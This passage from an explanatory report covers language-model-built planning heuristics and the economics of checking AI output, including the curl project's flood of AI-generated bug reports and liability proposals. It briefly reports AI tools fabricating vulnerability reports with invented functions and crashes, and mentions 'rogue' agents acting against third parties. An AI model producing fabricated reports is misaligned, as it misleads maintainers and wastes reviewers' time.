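A model can also write a heuristic for planning in general. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had models rewrite candidate heuristics hundreds of times, at an average cost of $16 to $33 per run. The best heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks, against 352 for the strongest existing one. They chose it from 18 runs by its results on those same tasks, so part of its lead may be luck.

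#### Heuristics that guarantee the shortest plan

Finding a shortest plan requires a different search, called A*. It always continues from the situation with the lowest sum of actions taken so far and actions remaining, as estimated by the heuristic. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* returns a shortest plan. Testing can't rule out that a model's heuristic overestimates in some rare situation.

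In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), the model has to prove in Lean that its heuristic never overestimates. To do so, it only has to show that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no single action lowers it by more than one. If the estimate starts at eight, for example, any plan must contain at least eight actions.

The heuristic for the lift domain counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor besides the current one where the lift has to stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger aboard, one passenger is waiting on floor 2 and another on floor 3, and all three want floor 5. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is the length of the shortest plan. If instead nobody is aboard and the two waiting passengers want each other's floors, the estimate is 6, a harmless underestimate. The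 shortest plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one floor twice.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the 13 domains tested. On 900 competition tasks, the resulting planner found 281 shortest plans, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the best existing planner of this kind. On 270 tasks from three unpublished domains, it found 67 and Scorpion found 51. The new planner left most tasks unsolved, but the plans it found were still guaranteed to be the shortest.

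*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a proof. The planner estimates distances by solving simplified tasks that ignore most of the facts, and the model writes a program that chooses which facts to keep. Ignoring facts can only make a task easier, so the estimate is never too high, whatever the model chooses. The gains were smaller, with the method matching or beating the best alternative in four of seven domains.

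### When no formal description exists

Both VAL and a planner need the rules in PDDL, and few businesses have them in that form. A delivery company's rules might cover vehicle capacity, drivers' hours and customers who are closed at lunch. A model can draft the PDDL, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having experts correct and approve it once per domain. But according to *TESS* (2026), most methods that use models to write PDDL are still limited to small classical problems and struggle with many objects.

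The description is then the main cost, much as the specification is for verified software. Suppose writing it takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, and automatic planning saves $20 of a dispatcher's time a day. The company recovers the $4,000 after 200 working days. If the description leaves out a rule that matters on one day in 100, and each resulting bad plan costs $1,000, the expected saving falls to $10 a day and the company needs 400 working days to recover the $4,000. VAL catches none of these bad plans, because they satisfy every rule in the description.

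Even experts make such mistakes. Pereira and colleagues found a competition task in which a floor tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it. VAL would have accepted a plan that moved a second robot onto the same tile. Searching for the shortest plan can make an omission worse. If the description leaves out the truck's capacity, the shortest plan may well put every parcel on one truck. A language model might avoid this because its training text mentions full trucks, but nothing in the loop requires it to.

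If someone writes a complete PDDL description, a planner can use the same files as VAL. A model is more useful when the rules exist only as ordinary programs or a simulator, which can test a finished plan but can't be read by a planner. Writing such checks may take fairly little work. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write critics for their tasks, and with small corrections these worked as well as the benchmarks' own. A company with a new kind of task would have no existing critics to compare them with, so it would have to audit accepted plans instead.

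Valmeekam and colleagues' results suggest when this loop saves money. With critics, o1-preview completed 65% of travel itineraries at a cost of $2.40 per request. If a travel agent charges $10 for the same work, the loop saves an average of $6.50 in fees per request, well above its cost. On trips through ten cities, o1-preview completed only 15.5% at $2.68 per request, so the loop would save an average of $1.55 in fees, less than it costs to run.

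### Choosing between a planner, a model and both

The choice depends on which tools can read the task and whether the planner finishes in time:

| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| A planner can read the task and usually finishes in time | the planner alone |
| The planner runs out of time on some tasks | the planner first, then a model with a validator |
| Only checking programs or a simulator exist | a model with those checks, then a person |
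| The plan must be the shortest possible | a planner with a heuristic that never overestimates |

An operator who uses both should run the planner first, because it costs much less. Half an hour of planning on one core costs about $0.03 at the rate assumed earlier. If output tokens cost $12 per million, an attempt that uses Gemini's full reasoning budget of 65,536 tokens costs about $0.79. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 tasks, and the results by domain imply that Gemini could solve at least 45 of those, or 36%. Both orders solve the same tasks, but running the planner first costs at most about $0.30 per task, while running the model first costs up to $0.80. When the planner fails, trying the model is worthwhile if a plan is worth more than about $2.20. If half an hour is too long to wait, the operator can shorten the planner's time limit or run both at once.

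An operator with many tasks in one domain should try a model-written heuristic before paying for a model on each task. At these prices, the 25 candidates from DeepSeek R1 cost about as much as one long attempt by Gemini. Jendrik Seipp, who helped show that models can now beat the best planners, said in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, and that a model can build planners instead. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) also favour this approach because the resulting planners are easier to maintain and hardly need a language model once they are running.

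## Who pays for checking and who bears the errors

The break-even rule assumes that the operator pays for every attempt and check and bears every loss. In practice, the loss often falls on a customer or a stranger, and sometimes one party generates the answers while another has to check them. Either arrangement can make a loop profitable for its operator even if the loop costs more in total than it saves.

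### When the deployer bears only part of the loss

Let s be the share of each loss L that falls on the deployer, the person or company that decides to use the loop. The loop looks profitable to the deployer when:

aF > g + v + s(1 − q)αL

In the $40 task, when the program misses 3% of errors and each missed error costs $1,000, an attempt saves an expected $12.84 but costs an expected $22.00, including losses from missed errors. The loop is therefore not worth running overall. But a deployer who bears only a tenth of each loss has an expected cost of $3.10, and so gains an expected $9.74 per attempt while other people lose $18.90. The loop is profitable for any deployer who bears less than 56% of the loss.

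Estimates of L, the harm caused by an error, often measure only sL, the share of that harm the deployer pays for. For example, Zellinger and Thomson used malpractice payouts to derive a figure of $333 per diagnostic error. If the average harm to patients were $3,330 per error, s would be 10%.

A low s also reduces the incentive to improve the verifier. The next table compares the program that misses 3% of errors with the one that misses 0.1%.

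| Deployer's share of the loss | Gain per attempt, α = 0.03 | Gain per attempt, α = 0.001 | Most the deployer would pay for the better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$9.16 | $10.33 | $10.33 |
| 50% | $1.34 | $10.68 | $9.34 |
| 10% | $9.74 | $10.96 | $1.22 |
| 4% | $11.00 | $11.00 | $0 |
| 1% | $11.63 | $11.02 | nothing |

Below 4%, the deployer makes more money with the worse verifier. When the verifier misses an error, the deployer saves an expert's $40 fee and loses less than $40 from the error, so it would lose money by catching the error.

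The deployer also has less reason to find out how many errors escape. If each error causes a $100,000 loss, a deployer who bears a tenth of it needs only 820 clean audits to show that the loop is profitable, compared with 8,200 for one who bears all of it. The rest of the risk goes unmeasured, and internal error estimates can be badly wrong. In one case, a judge model's estimated error rate was 3% for answers that were wrong at least 14% of the time.

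### When one side generates and the other checks

When someone sends work to a stranger, the sender pays the cost of generating it, g, and the stranger pays the cost of checking it, v. If an accepted answer earns the sender a reward R, and a is the probability of acceptance, sending the work is worthwhile for the sender when aR > g. This decision does not depend on v, so a fall in g can lead to many more submissions that cost far more to check than they are worth. Companies have a milder version of this problem when coding agents add to reviewers' work, because the same employer pays for both generation and checking and can change the arrangement.

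The best-documented flood of reports hit curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. From 2019, the project paid a bounty to people who reported genuine security vulnerabilities. The bounties totaled over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, according to CoClaw, a website that retells the story from posts by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours to check.

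At an assumed $100 an hour, checking a report cost $150 to $1,200. Only one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, so the team spent $3,000 to $24,000 on checking for each one it found. Someone who could produce reports with a language model for $1 each would profit if one in 1,000 earned the average bounty.

Many of the reports were fiction. One that Stenberg dissects in a set of slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), cited a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, Stenberg tried several remedies:

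- Asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day.
- Shaming them in public helped somewhat.

In January 2026, the curl team received seven reports in sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of that month.

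#### What happened after the bounty ended

With R at zero, nobody could profit from a bounty, but the reports kept coming. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. The invented reports had almost disappeared. It is hard to say how much of this came from ending the bounty, because AI tools were improving at the same time and other projects Stenberg asked saw the same trend.

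Better reports didn't reduce the work. If the volume doubled while the confirmed share rose from 5% to 15.5%, the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities still rose by nearly 80%. Stenberg also notes in his slides that good reports take longer to assess, because the team can't dismiss them at a glance.

The volume then rose further, from three or four reports a week in September 2025 (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025) to about ten a day by late October 2026 (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). At three person-hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four of the team's seven members full time.

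The curl project also now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Since 26 October, it has told people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of past submissions fell below the threshold for private handling. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Public reporting spreads the work of checking over more people and moves a little of the risk onto curl's users.

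#### Requiring evidence or a deposit

A sender can lower v by attaching evidence that works much like a certificate. For a vulnerability, the best evidence is a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says it now takes a prompt or two.

A reproducer shows that a program misbehaves, but somebody still has to judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl a batch of 45 reports with reproducers. The project had asked to take part. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of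 the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% correctly identified a vulnerability. The scanner's developer paid for the search, but curl's maintainers had to sort the results.

Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remain this trivial. Leaving could mean missing serious flaws, since an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had earlier found one of curl's worst in a long time.

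A refundable deposit would shift some of v back to the sender. With a deposit D that the receiver keeps after a rejection, sending a report is profitable only if aR > g + (1 − a)D. At a $1,150 bounty and a $1 cost per report, a $50 deposit would deter anyone whose chance of success was below about 4%. A $300 deposit, the cost of three hours of checking, would raise that threshold to 21% and exclude the typical reporter of 2026, whose reports are often worth having. Returning the deposit for ordinary bugs as well would partly fix this, but a deposit would still deter students and newcomers who can't judge their chances.

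Courts face a similar flood and have tried making the sender certify the work. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Social Europe, 2026). This rule has a better chance of working than curl's form did, because a lawyer can face far worse consequences for a false certificate than an anonymous bug reporter could for a false declaration.

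### The argument that unchecked output will spread

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), argues that these are early signs of a problem for the whole economy. It follows two costs. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to see whether something worked. Together these divide work into four zones:

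| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, Catalini and colleagues expect much of the newly automatable work to land in the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms there can produce output that meets whatever targets they measure but fails to do what people wanted. These firms keep the gains and pass much of the risk to others, so deploying without checks becomes "privately rational".

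The cost rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, a faultless reviewer costs $20, an error costs $1,000, and the deployer bears a tenth of it. The costs per task are:

| Method | Cost to the deployer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Generator, then reviewer, then expert if needed | $24.50 | $24.50 |
| Generator with no check | $10.50 | $100.50 |

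Skipping the review saves the deployer $14 but costs everyone combined, including the deployer, $76. In general, skipping it saves the deployer money when (1 − q)(sL − F) < v. With these numbers, the deployer stops reviewing once the generator is right two-thirds of the time. A deployer who bore the whole loss would keep reviewing until it was right 98% of the time. Between those two levels, a better generator makes unchecked answers less harmful on average, but the deployer stopped checking because the generator had improved.

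Catalini and colleagues also argue that the supply of human checkers will shrink, because people learn to recognise bad work by doing junior work, which firms are automating first. They cite a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% relative to others. That finding is about jobs, and it may take many years to learn whether having fewer junior workers now means worse reviewers later. They also warn against having AI check AI, and the errors shared by the nine-model panel support that warning.

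Their model is theoretical and not calibrated to data. Most of its conclusions follow from assuming that human time limits verification and that the two cost curves move apart. A deployer can't use it to estimate how large the Runaway Risk Zone is or how fast it is growing. The paper also identifies forces that could prevent the outcome, including tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect, faster training for human experts, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is watching closely.

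### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

AI is also making many checks cheaper. Two programs, one of them written by Claude, checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis for about $2 of computing. Models now write tests, reproducers and formal proofs that used to take experts days. If AI cut the price of the review in the last example from $20 to $2, the deployer would keep paying for it until the generator was right about 97% of the time, even if the law and s stayed the same.

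The disagreement is therefore about which part of checking gets cheaper. Running a formal check costs very little and will probably cost even less in future. Deciding whether the specification is right, or whether a strange crash in curl matters to anyone, still takes an expert's judgement. Catalini and colleagues seem right about tasks that need such judgement, but they may underestimate how much work people can turn into formal checks by asking for evidence with each answer.

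Reputation also raises s. Suppose a customer is worth $3,000 in future profit, notices half of the errors, and leaves after one in five of those. Each error then costs the deployer another $300 on average, which raises s from 10% to 40% when L is $1,000. This is still below the 56% needed to stop the loop in the $40 example.

Curl's maintainers show how strong this motive can be. They give no guarantees and have no legal duty to fix anything. Stenberg says they can't ignore reports because doing so would damage the project's name, and because some of them sell support to customers who expect secure releases. The maintainers bear little of the direct loss from a vulnerability, but they have worked nearly to exhaustion to prevent one.

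Reputation gives a deployer a reason to check only if customers can see the errors and connect them to the deployer. That incentive is much weaker when the victim is a stranger or the error surfaces years later. Even a firm with a lot to lose can fail to check. In spring 2026, as Frey recounts, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations and other AI errors, and opposing counsel found them before the firm did. Opposing counsel in a lawsuit is paid to look for mistakes, but most deployers' customers have no one doing this for them.

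### Payment per accepted result

A buyer can agree to pay only for successful attempts. For example, Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, cost $0.99 in 2025 for each conversation it resolved. The seller then pays for failed attempts and has a reason to make fewer of them.

Charging per accepted answer leaves the buyer with the loss from any error the verifier misses. Suppose a seller charges $20 per accepted answer on the $40 task, using the verifier that misses 3% of errors. The seller spends $3.12 on attempts and checks and keeps almost $17. The buyer saves $20 compared with hiring the expert but loses an average of $65, because 6.5% of accepted answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs $1,000. Refunding the price when an error is discovered would return only $20 of that $1,000.

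The seller earns a little from weak checking, because a wrong answer that passes brings in the same $20 as a right one. It therefore matters who controls the verifier. Intercom earned $0.99 per resolution, and it counted conversations in which the customer left without asking for more help, whether they had their answer or had given up. Buyers can avoid much of this problem by running the acceptance test themselves or auditing a sample of the seller's checks.

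MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's argument, predicts that software companies will increasingly sell outcomes and take on the risk. This is a forecast about revenue, and to show that such pricing reduces errors, somebody would have to audit the same service before and after its contract changed. There seems to be no public comparison of that kind.

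### Warranties and indemnities

A warranty that covers the full loss changes the seller's choice of verifier. At $1,000 per error, the seller in the last example would expect to pay out $65 per accepted answer with the weaker verifier and $2.33 with the better one. At a price of $20, the seller would profit only with the better one. A buyer can also treat the offer of such a warranty as evidence that the seller expects few errors, because a seller who knows that 6.5% of the answers are wrong would lose money on it.

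How much of a loss the seller bears depends largely on the contract. A contract that caps damages at the fees paid covers only $20 of the $1,000 loss, and the buyer still has to discover the error and prove where it came from. A buyer with complete cover may stop checking, which is a poor result if the buyer can find errors at lower cost than the seller. The seller's assets also limit what it can pay. If a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a circuit that causes a $90 million chip delay, it can cover at most about 2% of the loss, whatever it promised.

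An indemnity can also require the customer to cover the developer's losses. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would void contracts forcing others to indemnify the developer of a frontier model, and would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would similarly let a deployer who has to pay damages recover the part that was the developer's fault, and would stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Neither proposal is law, so the case for them still rests on how people are expected to respond to the incentive.

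### Insurance

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill. This can give the deployer a reason to check again, but only if the premium depends on the error rate. Insuring the $40 loop at cost would require a premium of $65 per accepted answer with the weaker verifier and $2.33 with the better one, the same amounts as for the warranty. A deployer charged $65 would shut the loop down. If the insurer charged everyone $5, the deployer would have no reason to buy the better verifier.

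The insurer has to pay for an oracle to measure e before it can set the right premium. It can spread that cost over many customers only if they use the same generator and verifier on similar tasks, because a false-accept rate doesn't carry over from one pair to another. But customers who share a model can also have claims at the same time. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims. If the 1% is instead the chance of a single flaw in a model they all use, the insurer has a 1% chance of 1,000 claims that year.

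Insurers have begun both to exclude AI losses and to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use from January 2026. A deployer whose policy includes one bears losses that the insurer would previously have covered, so s rises. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That gives the insurer a reason to test the tool before selling the policy. But if the tool was wrong 6.5% of the time in that assessment and its error rate stayed the same, the policy would not cover the losses from those errors.

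These terms show that insurers take the risk seriously. Finding out whether the terms make deployers check more carefully would require audits of insured and uninsured deployers doing similar work.

### Liability law

A court can in principle make the deployer pay the whole loss, but the share it actually pays, s, depends on how often victims notice the error, trace it, sue and win. If they notice half of the errors and recover their full loss for one in five of those, s is 10%. Raising s to 100% would require damages of ten times the loss, or rules that make errors easier to trace, such as a duty to keep records.

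The legal position in the United States is unclear. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. If a victim can't establish who is responsible, s may be close to zero for everyone involved.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this:

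| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | developers, and sometimes deployers | harm from defective AI systems |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | developers and operators | hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | developers | harm to third parties |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | developers | models' unintended actions against third parties |

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, liability will lead companies to put safety ahead of a fast release. The Hawley–Murphy bill would add criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senator Josh Hawley's call for new rules conflicts with the position of the White House and much of the Republican Party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier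 for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Most of these proposals focus on the developer, who makes the generator, but the deployer usually chooses the verifier and decides how many attempts to allow. If a developer has to pay for errors that a deployer's weak checks let through, it can improve the model, raise the price or refuse risky customers, but it can't easily improve the deployer's tests. Liability for developers alone will therefore have little effect on whether deployers choose the 3% or the 0.1% verifier, unless developers can recover part of the cost from careless deployers.

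The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these drafts. When its three sponsors released an outline in November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs emphasised civil penalties for violations, emergency powers to stop dangerous models and the freedom of states to adopt stronger rules. Unlike liability, such a penalty can be owed before anyone suffers a loss, so it can work against a developer too small to pay for a disaster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft also includes the liability for unintended actions. It is unclear whether this would cover ordinary escaped errors, such as a bad patch that a company installs in its own product and sells to customers.

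Some proposals would lower s. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect frontier developers from liability for certain critical harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Such a law would give developers a reason to publish these documents, but those that had done so would gain less from spending more on safety.

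The European Union is further ahead, with a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but not a company's lost profits, which make up most of L in the examples of software, chips and delivery plans.

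No before-and-after evidence exists yet for any of these laws, because none of the US bills has passed and the European rules start to apply only next week. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, so even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would not start before the middle of 2028. Until then, a deployer's share of the loss will depend mainly on its contracts, insurance and how much its customers can see.
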